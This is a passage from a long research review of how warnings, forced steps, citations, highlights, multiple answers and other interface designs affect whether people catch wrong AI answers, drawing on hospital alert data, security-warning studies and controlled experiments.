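Only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and 81% agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more. The time saved in checking is not a net saving, because it excludes the time spent answering. The experiment shows that users can welcome a step that slows them down and then accept more wrong answers because of it. The questions directed users' attention to what they wanted rather than to whether the answer was right. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a further question after the answer that would have users compare it with their requirements.

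### Alerts and warnings over months and years

Evidence about long-term use comes mainly from older warning systems. Hospital software can interrupt a doctor who is prescribing a drug, for instance because the patient's record lists an allergy. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, usually by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

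*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports an even higher rate. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, so marking an alert as serious made almost no difference. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option. This is the clearest example here of people completing a required step without thinking about it.

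Most of those overrides may still have been correct. The prescribed drug was the exact one listed as an allergy in only 9.7% of the alerts. In 70%, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the software could safely suppress 52–70% of the alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. But doctors also dismiss alerts that matter, and in all five studies that measured harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events.

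#### Repetition or too many false alarms

People may ignore alerts because they have seen them too often or because most alerts tell them nothing useful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

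These correlations compare different clinicians. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Other long-term records show slow change or none. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 60–66% of alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. There were only a few hundred of these alerts a year, all for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers.

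The effect of repetition is clearer in research on computer security warnings. In one field experiment, 102 students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings per weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Students rejected 87% of these apps at first. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same style of warning and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance. However, nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, so some may have learned that doing so was harmless.

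#### What carries over to AI answers

People will probably also pay less attention to an AI interface that interrupts them often and mostly for nothing, even when an interruption matters. Kuhn and colleagues saw a hint of this within a single session, when some participants came to ignore highlights on correctly transcribed words. Interruptions are likely to be frequent with chatbots, since one conversation can contain dozens of answers.

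The override rates themselves do not apply to chatbots. A doctor often has good reason to dismiss an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken the drug before, whereas chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer. A doctor who ignores an alert also keeps their own decision, while a user who ignores a prompt to check relies on the AI's answer.

Users may also lose patience with prompts long before they lose trust in the AI, because they notice every needless prompt immediately but may never find out that an answer was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback kept following models that were always wrong. By the last trials, the models still changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence and 44% of the time when they had started with high confidence.

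### Prompts for doubtful or important answers

Designers could limit resistance by interrupting only when an answer is likely to be wrong. How often such a prompt would interrupt needlessly depends on the AI's error rate as well as the accuracy of the software that detects errors:

> share of needless prompts = right answers flagged ÷ (right answers flagged + wrong answers flagged)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. These rates are invented for the example.

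| AI's error rate | Prompts per 100 answers | On wrong answers | On right answers | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 17 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 2% | 11.4 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 86% |

With the most accurate AI, someone who asks 20 questions a day would see about two prompts a day, but there would be a real error behind one only once every three days. The detector works equally well in every row, but its prompts become less useful as the AI improves. To keep needless prompts below half of all prompts at a 2% error rate, the detector could flag no more than about 1.6% of right answers. A stricter threshold might achieve that but would also miss more errors.

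Prompting only for important answers would reduce the number of prompts, and each useful prompt would prevent a more serious mistake. If one answer in ten is important and the AI is wrong in 2% of those too, the same detector would produce about one prompt per 100 answers instead of eleven, though 86% of prompts would still be needless. Software might also recognise some important actions, such as sending a payment, more easily than wrong answers. In the hospital data, prescribers dismissed alerts about dangerous reactions almost as often as other alerts, so it may help to keep prompts for important answers separate from routine ones.

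Designers can also let users reduce the friction by doing the work it is meant to encourage. Chen and Gero describe a design by Joshi and Vogel in which people must hold down the button to submit a short prompt, but the required time decreases as they write more. Chen and Gero also describe an interface by Collins and colleagues that asks users to confirm that they want to see the AI's prediction and reminds them how their own estimated performance compares with the AI's.

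#### Adapting to the user

Software can also decide when to offer help by monitoring the user. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) used mouse movements and the skin's electrical activity to detect when people were overloaded, then offered help from a language model. Accuracy rose from 41% at baseline to 62% when help was timed to these signs, compared with 51% and 55% in two conditions where it came at deliberately wrong or random moments. Poor timing also caused stress and frustration.

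That experiment timed help rather than friction. A prompt against overreliance may need a trigger other than overload, because people who accept a wrong answer may feel no strain. Communications of the ACM describes a more closely matched system from Buçinca's group at Harvard, which asks probe questions to estimate how much a user will rely on the AI and intervenes more when needed.

*When not to help* (2025) proposes predicting whether a person would decide correctly with and without advice, and offering it only when it would help. This is meant to keep people from tuning out constant advice and then ignoring good advice on unfamiliar problems. But software often misjudges what users intend and what they are paying attention to. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports that many products therefore let the AI choose when to help within limits the user sets. It also notes that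 most studies offer help only once, so they cannot show how people adapt to it.

### Leaving, and what developers have reason to ship

The experiments on friction described here could not measure whether people would switch tools, because participants had agreed to use the one assigned to them. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve their decisions. This is his expectation, and the article includes no figures to support it.

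*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined how people responded to breakdowns, such as misunderstandings, in 250,000 chatbot conversations. Many corrected the chatbot, rephrased their request or started again, while some dropped the topic without comment. This is only indirect evidence about added friction, because these people were responding to a failure rather than to a step a designer had added, and those who dropped a topic did not necessarily leave the product.

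Developers have reason to hesitate over adding friction, even without firm evidence that it drives users away. Friction immediately slows use and sometimes lowers ratings, while its benefit is an error that the user avoids and may never know about. Users also favor some designs that do not reduce overreliance. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the assistant whose questions led them to accept more errors. The first-person hedges that helped Kim and colleagues' participants also made them less willing to use the system.

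Developers' products fit these incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic both document that some of their products ask clarifying questions, while medical disclaimers have largely disappeared from chatbots' text answers. In July 2025, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, which helps users "work through problems step by step instead of just getting an answer". Because it is optional, it can help students who want to learn without annoying everyone else, but students who only want the answer can leave it off.

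The incentives may be stronger where an organisation chooses the tool and also pays for the mistakes, as a hospital or a bank does. Riva expects professionals in such fields to tolerate more friction. Their employer can also stop them from switching tools, but experience with drug alerts suggests that people who cannot switch may click through instead.

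## Whether checking an answer becomes easier

People skip checking AI answers partly because it takes work, so some designers try to make checking easier instead of prompting people to do it. A full check has four steps: noticing which claim may be wrong, finding evidence about it, judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and correcting the answer if it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot summarises a 30-page lease and writes that the tenant must give two months' notice. The tenant has to notice that this claim may be wrong, find the clause on notice, see that the two months apply only after the first year, and work out how much notice they must give now.

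The table shows what each design can do at best.

| Design | Noticing | Finding evidence | Judging | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | No | No | No | No |
| Delay or other forcing step | Gives time only | No | No | No |
| Well-placed hedge | Marks the answer, not the claim | No | No | No |
| Well-placed highlight | Yes | No | No | No |
| Link to a whole document | No | Partly | No | No |
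| Citation to the exact passage | No | Yes | Leaves less to read | Only if the passage contains the right answer |
| Explanation that shows its own error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several AI answers | Where they differ | No | No | Offers alternatives |

Help with one step of checking an answer can be wasted if the next step is too hard. Highlighting the notice period in an AI answer as doubtful is of little use to a tenant who then has to search a 30-page lease to check it. A link to the right clause also goes unused if nothing prompts the tenant to doubt the answer.

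### Explanations that allow verification

*In Search of Verifiability*, by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a joint decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is *complementary performance*, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

They compare useful explanations to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous amount of computing to colour the points of a large network in three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A path drawn through a maze is also easy to check, so a user can accept the AI's right answers after a quick look and save their effort for the mazes where it failed. The user and the AI together can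 then do better than the user alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the user.

Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, paths to all three would let the user compare them, but a path to only one is little help. Fok and Weld have not tested this last prediction.

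Their evidence is a list of 29 results from earlier experiments, each for one task in one study. They judged that in five cases the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people also achieved it when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement. For instance, they counted written reasons for quiz answers as verifiable, but not the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic task. The maze experiments provide stronger evidence because they varied the explanation while keeping the task the same.

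#### Cheap and expensive checks

The argument implies that the same kind of explanation will help much more on some tasks than on others.

| Answer | What the user can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A sum | The arithmetic, with a calculator | Whether the right numbers went into it |
| A quotation | The exact words, by searching the source | Whether the context changes their meaning |
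| A diagnosis | Whether the stated reasons match the scan or the patient's record | Whether another disease explains the findings better |
| A forecast | The past figures and the method | The outcome, until it happens |

An explanation of an AI's diagnosis can expose a serious flaw, as in Fok and Weld's example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But a diagnosis can be right or wrong whether or not the explanation is sensible, so a doctor who rejects the explanation still has to diagnose the patient from scratch. A biopsy could show whether the diagnosis is correct, but the explanation would at most have prompted the doctor to order it.

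Even perfect reasoning can't make a forecast certain. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults, and no explanation available beforehand could have shown which would default. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging reliance by strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate when it is more likely than the person to be right, whatever the outcome.

Even a perfect check leaves the repair to the user. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, would reach

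> 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, would reach only 55%. Both detect every error, but Blake can correct far fewer of them.

### Faster checks that missed more errors

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where everything people need to check an answer is on the screen, so they should do well if easy verification is enough. Its method, highlighted chain of thought, has a language model repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see, for example, that the "12" in the third line of a calculation came from the 12 apples in the question. These highlights show where a fact came from, whereas the earlier ones showed where the model was uncertain.

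The researchers recruited 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short texts were right. Each student had up to two minutes to judge each of ten answers, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same kind of text without the colours.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
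| Right answers judged right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut the time people spent by about a quarter, but people accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. They seem to have saved time more by checking less than by checking faster. In a set where half the answers are wrong, people spent about 173 seconds per wrong answer caught without highlights and 172 with them. People with highlights rejected fewer right answers, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from about 1.39 to 1.14 on the signal-detection scale.

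The drop in accuracy on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on right answers easily could be. This assumes that the spreads Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations between participants and that the groups were of similar size.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the highlights should improve overall accuracy in practice. At the rates in the table, this holds once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without them. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time. Under this time limit, checking would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

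Models that write in this way also make fewer mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average across four groups of standard tests, and by 11 points on a set of deliberately tricky puzzles. A developer could keep that gain while hiding the colours from the user.

The experiment shows a limit to Fok and Weld's argument. Readers could have verified every answer from the question, yet the aid made them worse at finding errors. This is probably because the colours show which facts the model used but not whether it used them correctly. If the model uses all the right numbers from the question but subtracts where it should add, its answer will look as well grounded as a correct one.

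### Citations to exact passages

Many chatbots attach links to their answers, which should help users find evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) examined the links in long reports that AI agents write after searching the web. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant content. But only 39–77% of the citations were factually accurate when compared with the source. A language model calibrated against human reviewers made these judgements. When the agents searched more extensively, their factual accuracy fell while the links looked as good as before.

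A user who clicks a link and sees only that the page is on the right subject has learned little about the claim. To judge the claim, they have to find the relevant sentence in the source and compare it with the answer. A citation to the exact passage removes the search, but the comparison remains, and how much work it takes depends on how closely the answer follows the source.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how long people take to check an answer against its citations. It compared seven ways of answering 480 questions, from lists of source extracts to free prose with citations added afterwards. Thirty-one crowd workers judged whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence. They were fastest when the answer consisted of direct quotations. Paraphrases of the same material took over 40% longer to check, and the freest prose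 took up to three times as long.

Quotations are quicker to check because the reader only has to make sure that the context does not change the meaning. A reader of a paraphrase also has to compare two wordings, and a sentence that combines several sources requires several comparisons. The answers that took longest to check averaged 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for quotations. The number of citations doesn't fully explain the difference, because Google's Gemini gave one per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than concise summaries written from the quotations.

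Freer answers also left more statements without support. When GPT-4 wrote the answer from memory and other software then looked for sources, the cited passages fully supported only 43% of sentences. The figure was 15% for Gemini's "double-check" feature in August and September 2024. When GPT-4 instead began by selecting word-for-word quotations from the sources and based its answer on them, 95–100% of citations supported at least part of their sentence.

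Quotations were easier to check but less useful as answers, because readers had to draw the conclusion themselves. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four accurate statements about the films and their directors but never answered the question. The concise version began with "No" and named the two directors. For medical questions, quoting also produced long lists that readers had to condense.

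Worledge and colleagues timed people who were paid to check every sentence and already had the passage in front of them. They therefore measured how long a check takes once someone decides to make it, but not how many ordinary users would check or how often those users would judge the evidence correctly.

#### Having software do part of the check

A system can prevent some errors before the user sees the answer. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for text based on a table, such as a summary of a basketball game. Where the summary needs a player's score, the model writes a placeholder that names the cell containing it. Software then copies the number, such as 30, from that cell, and a reader who points at the number sees where it came from.

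This cut average checking time by about 20%, and people found the task easier. In 20 test summaries, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right cell. A simpler method, which searched the table for any matching value after the text was written, found the right cell only 35–46% of the time because many players have the same number of points or rebounds.

The placeholder prevents copying errors, so readers no longer need to look for them, but they still have to judge the words around the number. A summary can give the right score and wrongly describe it as the player's best of the season. The method also assumes that the table is correct and contains the relevant facts, which is true for a match report but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

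For text sources, software can compare a quotation word for word with the original. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how often models backed clinical claims with quotations that passed this comparison. Even with the most generous matching of quotations to claims, the share was 63% for GPT-4.1 mini and 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was above 98% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The better models can therefore find and copy a passage almost every time, and software can reject the few quotations that do not match.

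An accurate quotation may still fail to support the claim. In the lease example, the chatbot could quote "two months' notice" exactly and leave out the next sentence, which exempts tenants in their first year. Checking that the quoted words appear in the lease would not reveal the omission, and a tenant who found them there might be less inclined to read on.

### A button for checking health advice

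Another approach is to put a checking tool beside the answer. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Half saw a highly conversational assistant and half a less conversational one. The researchers also varied the checking tool:

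- no tool;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence backed the answer;
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before going on.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Penn State's news service, reports that the icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of people clicked when it was optional. People also found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational assistant.

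This fits the four steps, since the icon only warned that errors were possible, while the button also searched for evidence on the user's behalf. But people who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so results from the optional button alone cannot show that clicking made them sceptical. The required button avoids this problem but interrupts everyone.

The more important limit is that every answer was false, so a button that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. Liao and Sundar also measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would act on it. A fuller test would include correct advice and measure whether the button raised confidence in it. A commercial version of the tool would also make mistakes, and a user who sees a false confirmation may be more confident than one who never clicked.

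### Several answers to one question

Zhang and colleagues' software compares many answers to the same question to find doubtful claims. A simpler design shows users several answers to compare themselves. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 252 people a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages that ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. They could not search for more information. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

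People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. Conflict between two passages also improved their scores on questions about the content, after adjusting for how many passages were correct, but conflict among three had no measurable effect on those scores. One participant said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. Comparing these counts for correct and incorrect AI answers shows how well the conflict helped people choose.

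| | Switched to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three passages agreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people about 25 percentage points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. By this measure, it made them more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The numbers are small and come from one question, but the result is plausible because participants could compare the passages only with each other, and some said they chose the one that seemed "more logical" or fluent.

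This design also cannot reveal a mistake that every answer repeats, a weakness it shares with Zhang and colleagues' scores. In the first row, 15 of the 16 people who started with the right answer switched after seeing two or three passages agree on the wrong one.

Several answers also take longer to read than one. The passages are up to 180 words long, so reading a second one could take most of a minute. Showing only the claims on which the answers differ would reduce the reading, but the user would still have to find out which version is right.

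### What people do when they are free to check

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what evidence people could use. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), however, in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot and any other source they liked. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions. Its answers contained working links, and a button on the page opened a web search for the question. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

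People mostly followed a fixed habit. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were more likely to open a web page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether the chatbot was wrong made no measurable difference. They evidently struggled with the first step, noticing which answers needed checking.

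Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. People who wanted to check an answer ran their own search instead. Preferring an independent source makes sense, but as a result most of the effort of supplying links was wasted here.

Visiting more web pages did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had given the chatbot the wrong answers that appeared most often in misleading search results, which helps explain why. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, but the chatbot's answer was a mosquito. Mosquitoes as a group kill many people, so it was easy to find pages that seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer. Judging whether those pages answered the question was harder, because a reader could overlook the word "single".

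People who consulted another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, tended to be more accurate, but only when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, Yazan and colleagues found no significant relationship between consulting another AI source and accuracy. Consulting a second AI may have done more to reassure people about right answers than to help them spot wrong ones.

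#### Requests for evidence in real conversations

Saved conversations show some of what people do outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 AI answers, each with the user's next message, from two collections of shared conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. A language model sorted the replies into those that asked for support ("What is your source?"), those that disputed the answer, and those that carried on without doing either.

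Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. This is more scrutiny than the experiments might suggest, but much of it came from a few conversations. Among conversations with at least five such cases, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates above 70%. These high-scrutiny conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people can see immediately that the advice was wrong when a program doesn't work.

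The answers seldom gave users much to inspect. About 32% contained phrases that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. A small audit found that a third of the detected phrases were false matches. After correcting for that, there were still about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. The saved records may omit some links that users saw. The conversations also end in 2025, so current products may do better.

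Expressions of uncertainty had little connection with what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, relative to carrying on. Users questioned and objected to answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. Sceptical users may be the ones who ask for links, so this does not show that links make people sceptical.

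These figures do not measure whether people verified the answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets only another assertion from the same AI. Biswas and Lin could not see clicks or searches outside the conversation, so a user who looked up an answer without saying so and then carried on counts as having accepted it. They also left out answers that got no reply, which would include many that people copied and used straight away.

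### Saving effort, moving it and replacing the check

A design saves effort when it reliably does one step of the checking and people still catch at least as many errors as they would without it. Drawing the path through the maze did this, and a citation to the exact passage can do the same for claims that a single passage can confirm or refute. Since people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, a link to the relevant clause may make a check worth the tenant's time when a link to the first page of the lease would not.

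Some designs raise a doubt or supply material but leave the user to do the checking. A warning is the clearest example, but a link to a long document, a set of conflicting answers and a string of quotations with no conclusion do the same. This can be reasonable for a lawyer, who has to read the clause anyway and may want the exact words more than a summary. For most users it is extra work, and many of them won't do it.

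The third possibility is that people treat the aid itself as the check. They finish sooner and feel more confident but miss more errors, as happened with the coloured reasoning steps. People shown the diagram of arguments in Villavicencio and colleagues' study also searched less and apparently clicked fewer links. Relying on an aid is reasonable if it is more accurate than the user's own check. Software is better than a person at confirming that a quotation matches its source, so a reader can leave that comparison to it. Relying on the coloured steps was not justified, because right and wrong answers carried the same kind of colours.

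Average checking time can fall because people check faster or because they skip the check. To tell which happened, an experiment has to include wrong answers that come with a convincing aid, such as a real quotation that does not support the claim, and record how many of them people accept.

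## Direct comparisons and how far the results carry over

Most experiments on overreliance test only one kind of design, and they use different tasks and measures, so their results cannot show which design works best. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three designs on the same questions.

### Three designs on the same questions

The 400 participants, all in the United States, each answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For the logic questions, the advice favoured the right option about as often as a wrong one. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and the researchers asked them not to consult other sources.

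Each person saw one of four versions of the advice:

- *plain advice*, which gave an answer and an explanation;
- a *disclaimer*, which added a reminder to "verify this information" to every piece of plain advice;
- *highlighting*, which coloured tokens red if their probability was below about 37% and pink if it was below about 61%;
- an *implicit answer*, which gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the conclusion.

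Like Schemmer and colleagues, the researchers left out cases where a participant's first answer already matched the advice. But they also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
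| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance, by 18 and 19 percentage points. They also seem to have increased underreliance. People used right advice 14 and 8 points less often, though neither drop was significant. The disclaimer reduced overreliance by 12 points, a borderline result (p = 0.05), and people used right advice no less often. It was the only design that significantly raised the ratio (p = 0.04).

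The evidence for that success is weak. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio for three designs on the logic questions and, at three thresholds, on the estimates. That makes twelve comparisons, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The ratio also tends to rise when people merely become more cautious. If the plain-advice group had accepted only 38% of wrong advice without getting better at recognising it, they would have accepted about 48% of right advice, giving a ratio of 1.27. General caution could therefore explain about half of the apparent improvement from highlighting.

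For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guessed 600, saw advice of 800 and settled on 700 would have a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward the advice. When the researchers counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, the implicit answer reduced reliance on misleading advice from 85% to 57% and on helpful advice from 91% to 67%. When they counted only near-complete adoption, the disclaimer reduced use of misleading advice from 32% to 21%, and highlighting reduced use of helpful advice from 47% to 30%. No design significantly improved the ratio for the jars at any threshold.

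None of the designs significantly changed final accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had followed the AI whenever only the AI was right and kept their own answer whenever only theirs was right.

#### Why caution did not become better judgement

None of the three designs gave participants much information about which advice was wrong. The disclaimer was the same every time, and the highlights marked improbable words, which are not necessarily wrong. Leaving out the conclusion made good and bad advice equally hard to use. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and Bo and colleagues suspect that some did not think it worth the effort.

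Participants who came to doubt the chatbot's advice also had few ways to check it, because they could not search the web or question the chatbot. Most had got the logic questions wrong on their own, so rejecting bad advice usually meant keeping a wrong first answer.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer did better because it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit without making the advice harder to use. The type of task may also matter, since a reader can check an argument about a logic question by rereading the question but cannot count the hidden beans in a photograph. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

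#### Confidence after wrong decisions

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one (p = 0.02 across all groups). Within individual groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting. People who saw the disclaimer and followed the advice gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice (p = 0.04). For the jars, confidence rose significantly more after right decisions than after wrong ones only with the implicit answer. These comparisons are within each group, so they don't establish that one design calibrated confidence better than another.

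Participants found the advice less helpful with any of the three designs than without one. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate. The implicit answer took the longest to use, while the disclaimer added almost no time.

Blanchard and colleagues call the experiment the most direct evidence to date that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This conclusion fits the highlighting result better than the disclaimer result. Highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice the most but had the least effect on reliance overall, while the disclaimer produced the only clear improvement in behaviour.

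#### Other comparisons

Other researchers have found the same trade-off with different designs. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or poorly. An AI that analysed the case without directly recommending an answer reduced both errors, but only when it performed poorly. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje (2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

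In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing users the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Written explanations, visual explanations and asking users to state their own confidence made no significant difference to how well they relied on the AI.

### Reviews and meta-analyses

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review of about 50 papers by the Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, grouped the remedies into explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions. The reviewers saw promise in first-person hedges and in explanations that help users verify an answer. They also recommended self-critiques, in which a model lists the flaws in its own output. In one study they cite, self-critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in summaries. In another, people agreed with 47% of wrong answers when they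 had relevant background facts and 61% when they did not.

In their review, Passi and colleagues gave a warning about each group of remedies: explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, models express their own confidence poorly, and forcing functions can lead to underreliance. They also advised against using every remedy at once, because the extra effort could backfire.

Some of the reported benefits look smaller once cases where the AI was right are included. For instance, in an experiment by Si and colleagues, showing arguments for and against a claim raised accuracy where a one-sided explanation was wrong but lowered it where that explanation was right.

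#### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who saw only the advice. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

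AI advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but most of the benefit came from the advice itself. Haag found no significant difference among explanations that showed which inputs mattered, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the AI's answer. These results may not apply to paragraphs written by a language model. And because Haag measured overall accuracy, a small average effect could hide a large gain where the AI was right and a large loss where it was wrong.

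#### The role of feedback

Explanations might help more if users learned how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, using the 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That analysis found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

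In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and were not told whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between people given AI explanations and either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| | Difference | 95% credible interval |
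|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues argue that feedback lets people learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer. This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the tasks or participants may explain the difference. A positive score also does not show that the explanations helped. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, which gave feedback, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

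### The break-even point

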